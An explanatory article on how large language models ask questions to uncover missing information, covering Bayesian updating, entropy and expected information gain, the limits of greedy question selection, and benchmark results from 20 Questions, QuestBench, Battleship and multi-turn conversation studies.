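# How Large Language Models Gather Hidden Information by Asking Questions

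## What does it mean for a language model to gather information by asking?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what a person types. Often the person leaves out something the model needs to reply well. Gathering information by asking means that the model asks questions, one after another, to find out what is missing before it answers or acts. Most of the theory comes from statistics, where researchers studied how to choose the next measurement decades before language models existed.

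Suppose a user asks a model to book a table for six on Friday evening. The model asks whether the dinner is for a birthday, and the user says yes. The model then asks whether any of the guests has trouble hearing in a noisy room. The user replies that her grandfather does. The model books a quiet restaurant.

This short exchange has all the parts of the problem. The model is the questioner and the user is the answerer. The model needs to know whether a quiet or a lively place would suit the party, which the user has not said. This unknown is the hidden target, θ. Even before the first answer, one kind of place is more likely than the other. The probabilities of the possible targets at any moment make up the model's belief, which is called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing questions by calculation,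 uses x for a question, y for its answer, and hₜ₋₁ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁) for the history, which is everything said before question t.

A target can be more complex than a choice between two kinds of restaurant. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) deals with targets such as a student's skills or a person's political opinions, which nobody can observe directly and whose possibilities are hard to list. The paper therefore represents the target by the answers the person would give to all the questions not yet asked.

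### Updating a belief

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) already described sources that choose each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it, and illustrated them with toy languages of three or five letters. The text that a user or developer gives a model is its prompt, and changing the prompt changes the probabilities. Developers can also train an existing model further, which changes the numbers inside it and so its behaviour in every later conversation.

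Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a belief when an answer arrives. It needs the prior and, for each possible target, the likelihood, which is the probability of this answer to this question if that target is the true one. The rule is

p(θ | x, y) = p(θ) · p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)

where the vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the overall probability of the answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

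In the dinner example, suppose with invented numbers that seven in ten parties of six want a quiet restaurant and the other three want a lively one, so the priors are 0.7 and 0.3. Birthdays make up 20% of the quiet dinners and 60% of the lively ones. When the user says that it is a birthday, multiplying each prior by the matching birthday rate gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for quiet and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for lively. Dividing each by their total, 0.32, gives posteriors of about 0.44 for quiet and 0.56 for lively, so after one answer lively is the more likely preference.

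That posterior serves as the prior for the second question. If half of the quiet parties include someone who is hard of hearing, and a tenth of the lively ones do, the answer about the grandfather raises the probability of "quiet" to about 0.80. This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once the kind of dinner is fixed. If grandparents turn up mostly at birthdays, the second pair of likelihoods should depend on the first answer. A more serious limitation is that a target with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the user says, so a model that never considered a picnic can't arrive at one by Bayes' rule.

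A model can get its likelihoods from its own predictions. If the prompt states that the user wants a quiet dinner and then asks whether it is for a birthday, the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next word is an estimate of the likelihood. Choudhury and colleagues obtain their likelihoods this way. An alternative that takes less computation, called in-context updating, is to skip the arithmetic, leave the history in the prompt and let the model infer directly from it. The result is not guaranteed to agree with Bayes' rule, so Choudhury and colleagues write such a belief as p(θ; h), with a semicolon where a true conditional probability would have a bar.

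### Measuring uncertainty

To compare questions, we need a measure of how uncertain a belief is. The usual measure is entropy, in bits. If N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, the number of times you must halve N to reach one. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Eight equally likely objects have an entropy of three bits, and three yes-or-no questions will find the right one if each halves the remaining objects, from eight to four to two to one. Shannon and Weaver credit the statistician J. W. Tukey with the word "bit", short for binary digit. One reason they give for using a logarithm is that it makes information add up as people expect, so two punched cards hold twice as much as one, although the number of possible messages is squared.

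When the possibilities are not equally likely, the formula becomes

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

with one term for each possibility. An example from Plus' *Information is bits*, an article in an online mathematics magazine, has three letters: A turns up half of the time, B and C a quarter of the time each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A questioner who begins with "Is it A?" is finished after one question half of the time and needs a second one otherwise, which also comes to 1.5 on average.

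A useful question can leave the model less certain than before. In the dinner example, the prior of 0.7 against 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The birthday answer raises the entropy to 0.99 because it is evidence against the option the model had thought more likely. The detail about the grandfather then lowers it to 0.73. The birthday question was still worth asking, because a "no" was more likely and would have lowered the entropy to 0.67, and the entropy falls on average over both replies. This average reduction, called the expected information gain, is the usual measure of a question's worth.

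Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so one bit of doubt about the colour of the napkins counts as much as one bit of doubt about a nut allergy. Shannon and Weaver likewise set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

### Fixed and adaptive questioning

In adaptive questioning, each question depends on the earlier answers; in the notation above, the questioner chooses xₜ after looking at hₜ₋₁. A fixed list, like a paper form, puts the same questions to everybody. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small guessing game in which the target is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the questioner can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. If the shark is a great white, which bears live young, a fixed list needs all three questions, because any two leave some pair of animals indistinguishable.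 An adaptive questioner needs only two. It first asks whether the animal lays eggs. If the answer is yes, it asks about feathers to tell the penguin from the turtle; if no, it asks about gills to tell the shark from the dolphin. Four equally likely animals have an entropy of two bits, so no strategy of yes-or-no questions can identify the target in fewer than two questions on average.

When the hidden information is about a person, adaptive questioning helps because each answer can show what to ask about next. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics test for one student. The first problem is to share 3.9 litres of juice among 13 friends, and the student gets it wrong. The difficulty may be the division or the decimals. A fixed test continues with problems that mix the two skills, so the cause remains unclear. The adaptive test follows with a problem that needs only division,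 then one that needs only decimals, and the answers show that the student divides well but has trouble with decimals.

In principle, the best adaptive strategy can never do worse than the best fixed list of questions, because it can ignore the answers and work through the list. Bayesian experimental design is the statistical theory of choosing the next measurement by its expected value under a probability model. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), a paper in this field, calls fixed designs generally suboptimal because they don't use earlier results to guide later choices. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a survey of the field, finds the theory especially effective when choices are made in sequence.

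In practice, adaptive questioning does not always help. Huang and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles and problems about gene regulation with some of the facts withheld, and let them ask for the missing values. For the same total number of requests, the models often obtained more of what they needed when they spread the requests over several turns than when they made them all at once. In school mathematics problems, though, a limit of one request per turn often led the models to stop too early and guess. Adaptive questioning also has other drawbacks. The questioner must update its beliefs while the answerer waits, and *Deep Adaptive Design* describes doing this in real time by the conventional method as infeasible for all but unusually simple probability models. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023), which deals with psychology experiments, warns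 that participants may notice the questions adapting to them and behave differently, and that a wrong probability model may do especially severe damage when it is also used to choose later questions.

### The same pattern elsewhere

A "question" here is any action that returns an informative result. Choudhury and colleagues include document retrieval, web searches and calls to external software functions, as well as questions to a user. A doctor can ask a question by ordering a blood test. Queries differ considerably in price, delay and risk, though Huang and colleagues, like many others, treat them all as equal in these respects.

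Several otherwise different kinds of work fit this pattern. In task clarification, the target is what the user meant by an underspecified request, such as the one for a table for six, and the model asks about whatever the request left out. In preference learning, the target is a person's taste. Choudhury and colleagues, for instance, let a model ask five multiple-choice questions to learn what films somebody likes. In diagnosis, the target is the disease or fault behind the symptoms, and the order of questions matters. In one of the clinical pathways that Huang and colleagues use, the next examination depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic. In tutoring, the target is what the student can and cannot do, and the questions are exercises.

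### Twenty Questions

Much of the research uses 20 Questions, a parlour game that people were playing by the 1780s. The answerer thinks of something, and the questioner may ask up to twenty yes-or-no questions, which the answerer must answer truthfully. A direct guess ("Is it a penguin?") counts as a question, and the questioner wins by guessing correctly within the twenty questions.

Psychologists studied the game long before computer scientists did. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts studies which found that children move from testing one possibility at a time to asking questions that narrow down the possibilities. The game also suits research on language models because each round has one right answer, which makes scoring easy, and the experimenter can measure the questioner's progress after every turn. Performance can also be compared with a mathematical limit. Gao and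 colleagues prove that T yes-or-no answers supply at most T bits about the target, so twenty answers can single out one object among at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ones. To reach this limit, every question must split the remaining candidates in half. Two mathematicians on a Polish television version of the game came close to this by asking where the word stood in the alphabet.

The game is also easier than most of the tasks it represents. It is clear whether an animal has feathers, but a question about a person's taste in films may have no clear answer, even for someone who knows that person well.

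In the usual experiment, one model asks questions and a second model, which knows the target, answers them. Choudhury and colleagues use 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects as targets, and never show the questioner these lists. Their answerer sees only the target and the current question, so earlier turns cannot affect its reply. After each turn, the experimenters also extract the questioner's best guess without adding it to the conversation history, so they can plot success against the number of questions asked. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, add a third model, the "pruner", to track the remaining candidates. Their targets are the world's 40 most populous cities, which gives a starting entropy of log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. If the questioner asks whether the city is in Asia and the answer is no, the pruner removes every Asian city.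 An answer that left 20 of the 40 cities would provide exactly one bit of information.

Using a model as the answerer is cheap enough for experimenters to run hundreds of games, but its replies can be wrong, whether or not they resemble a person's. Gao and colleagues measured these errors before choosing an answerer for their variant of the game, in which the target is the main idea of a research paper and the possible replies are "yes", "no" and "unknown". On 795 replies that people had labelled, the best of three candidate models matched the human label 94.0% of the time and the worst 78.4%. The best model confused "yes" with "no" in only 1.1% of cases, so most of its errors involved "unknown". The type of error matters when the questioner rules out candidates after each reply, because a single false "no" can permanently eliminate the true target.

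## What makes one question better than another?

A questioner has to choose a question before knowing the answer, so it must judge the question by all the answers it might get. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average fall in entropy across those answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Two ways to calculate the gain

In symbols, with H for entropy,

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) · H(θ | x, y)

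where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The first term is the entropy of the present belief, and the sum is the entropy that the questioner expects to be left with after the answer. In the dinner example, the birthday question has a 0.32 chance of leaving 0.99 bits and a 0.68 chance of leaving 0.67. The average is 0.77, against 0.88 at the start, so the question is worth about 0.11 bits.

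The same number comes out of a formula that starts from the answer:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(θ) · H(y | θ, x)

The first term is the predictive entropy, which is how uncertain the answer is before the question is asked. The sum is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known. A "yes" with probability 0.32 gives a predictive entropy of 0.904 bits. Knowing that the party wanted a quiet place would not settle whether the dinner was for a birthday, because a fifth of quiet dinners are. Knowing that they wanted a lively place would not settle it either, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.797 bits. Subtracting gives about 0.11 bits again.

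The two formulas agree because the total uncertainty about the target and the answer doesn't depend on which is revealed first. If the target comes first, the total is 0.881 bits for the target plus 0.797 for what is still unknown about the answer. If the answer comes first, it is 0.904 bits for the answer plus 0.774 for what is still unknown about the target. Both sums are 1.678 bits, and rearranging them gives the two formulas, 0.881 − 0.774 = 0.904 − 0.797. The answer therefore carries as much information about the target as the target carries about the answer, and information theorists call this amount the mutual information.

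The second formula is often easier to use. There may be thousands of possible targets but only two or three possible answers, and a language model can estimate the entropy of the answers from its own predictions.

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) introduced the measure by applying Shannon's entropy, from communication theory, to experiments, with a prior distribution representing what the scientist already knows. The measure was meant for experiments whose object is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

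### Even splits, uneven splits and noise

Suppose the target is one of eight equally likely animals, four of which have feathers. The questioner's belief has an entropy of three bits. The table compares four questions. In the third row, the answerer gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, and in the fourth, the question is unrelated to the animal.

| Question | Predictive entropy | Entropy of the answer if the target were known | EIG |
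|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feathers? (reply always right) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Is it the penguin? (reply always right) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Does it have feathers? (reply wrong 10% of the time) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Did the coin I just tossed land heads? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The penguin question has a one in eight chance of ending the game. Otherwise, seven animals remain, with an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The expected entropy after the question is therefore 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, which is 0.54 bits less than the initial three. With the unreliable answerer, a "yes" to the feathers question gives the four feathered animals a combined probability of 0.9 and the other four a combined probability of 0.1. The entropy is then 2.47 bits, so a 10% error rate removes almost half of the information.

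Predictive entropy ranks the questions differently, scoring the unreliable feathers question and the coin question at one bit each, well above the penguin question. If the reliable feathers question is not available, a questioner that uses predictive entropy may ask about the coin and learn nothing. It would also choose the unreliable feathers question over the penguin question, a smaller mistake because the penguin question is only very slightly more informative. An answer can be uncertain because the target is unknown or because the reply is partly random. Expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty due to randomness, since only uncertainty about the target is useful.

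When the target fully determines the answer, predictive entropy equals expected information gain because there is no remaining uncertainty to subtract. The best yes-or-no question is then the one that comes closest to an even split. Predictive entropy can mislead when someone who knows the target could reasonably answer either way. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up values for a game about celebrities. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the questioner knew who the celebrity was, so the expected gain is only 0.01 bits. "Is this person an artist?" has a lower predictive entropy of 0.56 bits but a higher expected gain of 0.15 bits.

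*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) describes the same fault in placing temperature sensors in a building. If an engineer always adds the sensor whose reading is hardest to predict, the sensors tend to end up along the edges of the building, because readings from sensors that are far apart are the least useful for predicting one another. A sensor at the edge wastes part of its range on the area outside.

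Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, compared ways of choosing questions to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each question offered two lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars. In tests on 1,000 simulated people whose choices were partly random, picking the question with the most uncertain answer identified the right theory significantly less often than picking questions at random, while picking by information gain did better than random.

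An estimate of expected information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) deliberately calculated it from a list of 100 mammals when the target could be any animal. This gave "Is it a mammal?" an expected gain of about zero, though it is one of the best opening questions when the target could be any animal.

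### Why the best next question can be a poor start

Greedy selection means asking the question with the highest expected gain, updating the belief and repeating. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces this rule to Lindley, who proposed continuing until the experimenter has gained a preset amount of information. With eight animals and a reliable question for every even split, greedy selection finishes in three questions, the minimum possible.

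Greedy selection can also fail badly. For example, a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, wired so that the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, and the target is whether the lamp is on. If the questioner learns only that the upstairs switch is up, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so the questioner has gained no information about the target. The same is true of learning only the downstairs switch's position. Together, the two answers determine whether the lamp is on, a gain of one bit.

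The questioner could also ask a neighbour, who can see the lamp from across the street, reports its state correctly 80% of the time and will answer only once. The neighbour's report has a predictive entropy of one bit, of which 0.72 would remain if the lamp's state were known, so asking the neighbour gains 0.28 bits. Asking about either switch alone gains nothing, so a greedy questioner asks the neighbour first. If it may ask only two questions, it has one left, and asking about a single switch still gains nothing. It finishes with 0.28 bits and an 80% chance of being right, whereas asking about both switches would have made it certain.

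Golovin and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger. Their construction amounts to a game in which the target is one of 1,024 numbers, each written with ten binary digits. The questioner can ask whether any given digit is a one, but the answerer has tossed a coin beforehand to decide whether to tell the truth about all the digits or lie about all of them. The questioner can also ask how the coin landed or ask about a single number ("Is it 37?"), and the answerer always answers these questions truthfully. Eleven questions are enough, one about the coin and ten about the digits. But if asked first, any of these eleven gives no information about the target, while "Is it 37?" gives about 0.01 bits. Greedy selection therefore tries the numbers one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average.

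Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty doesn't help, because the proof covers every rule that scores a question only by what its answer could lead the asker to believe about the target.

Looking more than one question ahead solves this problem. A questioner that compares pairs of questions will find that asking about both switches gains one bit, and that asking about the coin makes every digit question useful. How far it must look depends on the problem. If a lamp had three switches and was on whenever an odd number of them were up, the answers about any two would gain nothing, so the questioner would have to compare triples. The number of combinations to consider grows quickly with each step. With ten candidate questions and two possible answers to each, there are 20 for one step, 400 for two and 8,000 for three.

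No known method quickly finds the best possible tree of questions for every large problem. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, cites a proof that finding this tree is NP-complete. Golovin and colleagues add that even guaranteeing a result close to the best is computationally hard.

It is less clear how often ordinary questioning resembles the staircase. Kriz and colleagues trained one model to consider only the next question and another to consider the next two. The model that looked two questions ahead did substantially better in an artificial diagnosis task, which was built so that the questioner first had to obtain context with no immediate value. Its advantage was smaller in 20 Questions. This suggests that greedy selection is a reasonable default in that game, but a doctor or technician may often need to ask which version of a test or machine is involved before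 any other answer is very useful.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee when questions have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let F(A) be the expected information from asking all the questions in a set A. Then F is submodular if

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B)

whenever B contains everything in A and x is a question outside B. In other words, a question adds at least as much to a short list as to a longer list that includes the short one. The staircase violates this condition, because the downstairs switch adds nothing to an empty list and a whole bit to a list that already has the upstairs switch.

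If F is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as the list grows, then k greedily chosen questions achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k questions could achieve. Krause and Guestrin take this result from work by Nemhauser and others in 1978. At any point, adding all k questions of the best list would close the gap between what the greedy list has gained and what the best list would gain. With diminishing returns, the separate contributions of those questions add up to at least as much as their joint contribution, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does no worse than that question. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps less than 1/e of the original gap is left. For two questions the guarantee is 75%, whereas greedy selection got only 28% in the staircase example.

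Krause and Guestrin prove that information gain is submodular if the answers are independent of one another once the target is known. The dinner example made this assumption about birthdays and hearing. The assumption fails in the staircase example, because anyone who knows that the lamp is on can work out the position of one switch from the other. Krause and Guestrin also show that, if the conjecture that P and NP are different is true, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more than 63% of the maximum information gain in every such problem.

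### From fixed lists to adaptive questioning

The 63% guarantee applies to a fixed list of questions. It does not automatically hold when the questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because a particular answer can make another question more valuable even if that question becomes less valuable on average.

In the dinner example, asking whether a guest has trouble hearing is worth 0.117 bits before the model asks whether the party is for a birthday. If the answer is no, the value of the hearing question falls to 0.079 bits. If the answer is yes, the model is less sure what kind of place to book, and the value rises to 0.147 bits. The average over both answers is 0.101 bits, less than at the start, so a fixed list of questions has diminishing returns. But for an adaptive questioner that has just heard "yes", the hearing question is worth more than it was at the start.

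*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) therefore defines a stricter condition. Further answers must never increase the expected benefit of a question not yet asked, whatever answers have come in so far. When this holds and no question has a negative expected benefit, greedy selection with k questions achieves at least 63% of the expected benefit of the best adaptive strategy with k questions. Golovin and Krause warn that the condition does not suit problems in which asking one question makes another more useful.

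Information gain fails this stricter condition, adaptive submodularity, even in the dinner example. The total prior probability of the targets ruled out by the replies satisfies it if every target gives one definite answer to every question. Generalised binary search chooses the question expected to rule out the most probability. With reliable yes-or-no answers, it picks the most even split, so it makes the same choices as greedy information gain.

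A guarantee of ruling out 63% of the probability could still leave 370,000 of a million equally likely targets, a gain of under one and a half bits. A more useful guarantee limits the number of questions needed to identify the target. Golovin and Krause prove that generalised binary search needs on average at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely target. Earlier proofs, which they cite, have the logarithm without the square. For eight equally likely animals the squared factor is about 9.5, which is no help because naming the animals one by one never takes more than seven questions. For a million equally likely targets that the best strategy finds in twenty questions, the bound is about 4,400 questions, which is far more than twenty but far fewer than going through the list would take.

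Nowak obtains a stronger result by assuming more about the available questions. First, there must be a mixture of questions for which the answers are "yes" and "no" about equally often, whatever the target. Second, any question must be connected to any other by a path of small steps, each of which changes the answer for only a few targets. Some question along such a path usually splits the remaining targets almost evenly, so generalised binary search needs at most a constant times log N questions for N targets. In the most favourable case, where each step changes the answer for only one target and an exactly balanced mixture exists, Nowak's formula gives an upper limit of 35 questions for 2²⁰ targets, against a minimum of 20. A game that allowed only questions such as "Is it the penguin?" would fail the first requirement, because the answer to almost every question would be "no" for almost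 every target.

Nowak extends the result to unreliable answers by lowering the weight of targets that disagree with a reply instead of ruling them out. The number of questions is still a constant times log N, as long as each reply is more likely right than wrong and errors are independent when a question is repeated. Under these conditions, asking an answerer with a 10% error rate three times and taking the majority would reduce the error to 2.8%. But a person who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) studies such persistent errors and finds that greedy information gain can still be close to optimal if the noise leaves the answers distinguishable enough. If the answers are too hard to distinguish, greedy selection fails to pick informative questions.

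### How detailed should the target be?

The staircase problem disappears if the questioner tries to learn the positions of both switches instead of the state of the lamp. Each question about a switch then provides a full bit of information, so a greedy questioner asks about both and can work out the state of the lamp from the answers.

But a more detailed target can waste questions. Golovin and colleagues give an example in which a patient has one of 100 equally likely diseases, each with its own test, and the doctor needs to know only whether it is the single contagious one. The test for that disease is enough. If the target is the exact disease, though, every test looks equally good at first, so greedy selection may go through them in order and need about 50 on average.

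They propose a compromise called EC², which keeps the detailed possibilities but counts only the distinctions between those that call for different conclusions. Each pair of such possibilities is joined by a line, and ruling out either one cuts it. A question's score is the number of lines it is expected to cut, with lines between likelier possibilities counting for more. In the staircase example, there are four combinations of switch positions and four lines between them. Asking about one switch cuts three of those lines, so the question gets credit for progress that information gain about the lamp doesn't measure.

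EC² is still greedy. The neighbour's report would cut 84% of the total weight and a switch only 75%, so EC² would ask the neighbour first and need three questions where two would do. But it does protect against very long searches like the 512-question one. Golovin and colleagues prove that its expected number of questions exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. Their proof relies on a theorem from an early version of Golovin and Krause's paper, and the later version has a squared logarithm instead of a logarithm.

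### What information gain leaves out

Expected information gain doesn't account for the effort needed to answer a question. When some questions take more effort than others, a common adjustment is to rank them by gain per unit of effort. Krause and Guestrin show how to keep the 63% guarantee for fixed lists by combining this ranking with a search over small starting sets. The ranking doesn't determine whether a model should ask at all, because that depends on whether the information gained is worth the user's time.

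Information gain also treats all errors alike. Suppose a host doesn't know which of two equally likely napkin colours a guest prefers, or whether the guest has a nut allergy, which has a probability of 5%. The napkin question gains one bit and the allergy question only 0.29, so a questioner that maximises information gain asks about napkins first. *Active Inference with People* (2026), a paper on experiments that adapt to their participants, calls information gain a purely epistemic objective for this reason. When some outcomes are better than others, as in a clinical trial, researchers usually use decision theory, which values a question by how much its answer is expected to improve the action that follows.

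## How well do models ask questions when simply told to?

The simplest way to get a language model to ask questions is to tell it to in the prompt. The model then writes questions as it writes any other text, without calculating information gain. In the dinner example, it could book a restaurant without asking anything, ask whether the dinner is for a birthday after the user has said so, or ask about napkins, which don't affect the choice. It could also ask good questions and then book a noisy bar anyway. Researchers have found faults of all these kinds, though newer models largely avoid some of them.

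The first experiments mostly tested whether a chatbot could play a guessing game. *Chatbots as Problem Solvers* (2023) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT as both questioner and answerer in 20 Questions, and added rules about the use of Spanish and English to make the game less familiar. Later studies measured how good the questions were.

### Finding the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) reduces the task to a single choice. Each incomplete problem in the benchmark lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model must pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. It can ask how many she had at first, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. Only the first choice is right, because the problem already gives the number she ate. A problem missing several facts becomes one of this kind once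 the questioner has found all but one, so Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit for harder cases.

The mathematics problems are at school level, written in words or as equations, and involve three or four quantities on average. The logic puzzles involve 38 properties on average. They give rules about an imaginary Alice, for example that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and ask whether she has another property. In the planning problems, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. Some planning problems need no question. Random guessing would take about six tries on average to find a right question in logic and 18 or 19 in planning.

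The table shows how often four models chose correctly without worked examples or an instruction to reason. OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

| Model | Maths in words | Maths in equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
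| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 97% | 27% | 24% |

An ordinary search program that looked ten steps deep found a right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems. The experiments ended in March 2025, and today's models are much better at logic and planning, so the percentages are a poor guide to their scores.

When the experimenters put the missing fact back, GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, yet it had picked the right question for only 27% of them. This exaggerates the gap between solving and asking, because the answer to a completed puzzle is true or false, and one lucky guess was enough for a puzzle to count as solved. Lucky guesses are much less likely in planning. Counting only the planning problems that GPT-4o could solve raised its score for picking the right question from 24%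 to 33%, so being able to solve a problem helped but was far from enough to ensure that it asked the right question.

A model also has no reason to ask if it doesn't notice that information is missing. Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" to the incomplete ones. In planning, 42% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of all the planning problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%.

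### A whole game of questions

QuestBench supplies the possible questions and ends before the model gets an answer. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had models write their own questions and act on the answers in a version of the board game Battleship. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. One player, the Captain, tries to sink them in as few shots as possible. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of the other player, the Spotter, who can see the whole board. The Captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game.

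There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, far too many for fifteen yes-or-no answers to identify the right one, so the Captain must also learn from the shots.

To compare models with people, Grand and colleagues recruited 42 participants, who played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards and earned a bonus for accurate shooting. Three models then played Captain on the same boards, three times each, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The experimenters scored each question by translating it into a short program and running it on a large sample of boards that the Captain could not yet rule out. They assumed that 10% of answers are wrong, which limits the expected gain to 0.53 bits per question, as in the feathers example above.

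In the table, the targeting score combines the share of ship squares the Captain hit with the share of shots that hit a ship. A perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | Expected gain per question, in bits | Questions that gain nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
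| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| Llama 4 Scout with Bayesian calculation | 0.49 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o with Bayesian calculation | 0.51 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.782 |
| Program that only shoots | – | – | 0 | 0.614 |

Almost a fifth of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, were redundant because the Captain already knew enough to work out the answer. One was "Is there a ship in row A?" Llama also tended to use up its questions at the start of the game, leaving none for doubts that came up later. People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and saved some. GPT-5 asked better questions than people did, whereas an earlier Battleship study by Grand, Pepe and colleagues, *A Llama Sunk My Battleship!*, had found language models far worse than people at asking questions.

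People's questions helped less than one might expect. The program in the last row, which never asks questions, did as well as the human pairs, who asked eight a game. It always fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, given the earlier shots.

### What calculation added

Grand and colleagues then moved three decisions from the models to a program, one at a time. The program chose a question by having the model propose up to ten and asking the one with the highest expected information gain. It chose a shot by updating the probabilities of the sampled boards after each answer and firing at the square most likely to be a hit. It chose between asking and shooting by comparing the current chance of a hit with the chance after one more question.

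Asking better questions improved Llama's targeting only slightly. Its expected gain per question nearly doubled, to 0.47 bits, and redundant questions fell to 0.2%, but its targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When the program chose the shots and Llama asked the questions, the score rose to 0.685. Llama's main weakness was therefore using the answers, which a test that scores only the questions would not have shown.

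With all three calculations, Llama beat people in 82% of comparisons, up from 8% without them. It beat GPT-5 in 67%, up from 0%, at about 1% of the cost. Each comparison pairs separate games that two Captains played on the same board, and the Captain who sank the ships in fewer shots wins. GPT-5's targeting score rose only from 0.716 to 0.722 when the program chose its questions and shots.

The same approach worked in Guess Who?, in which the player must identify one of 100 characters with eight yes-or-no questions and a single guess. In principle, seven questions are enough if each splits the remaining characters evenly. GPT-4o identified the character in 62% of games by itself and in 90% with calculated questions and guesses, while Llama improved from 30% to 72%. Both games suit the method because a program can list or generate the possible targets, but nobody can write such a program for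 everything a user might want.

### Answering before the facts are in

In ordinary use, people often leave something out of a request without telling the model to ask about it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studied what models do then by giving them the same task either all at once or in pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the version in pieces, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time.

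A second model plays the user. It reveals at most one piece of information per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation, so if the model being tested asks about melting, the user will probably reveal the piece about melting. The user keeps revealing pieces even if the model asks nothing. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has revealed everything. The tasks also include writing programs, database queries and commands for other software, describing tables and summarising documents.

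Across 15 models and 600 instructions, scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1's score fell from 97% to 73% in programming and from 93% to 46% in database queries. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message.

The models kept most of their ability to do the tasks but became much less consistent. Each model attempted each task ten times. The scores of its best attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the models have the ability, and attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models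 take them to mean.

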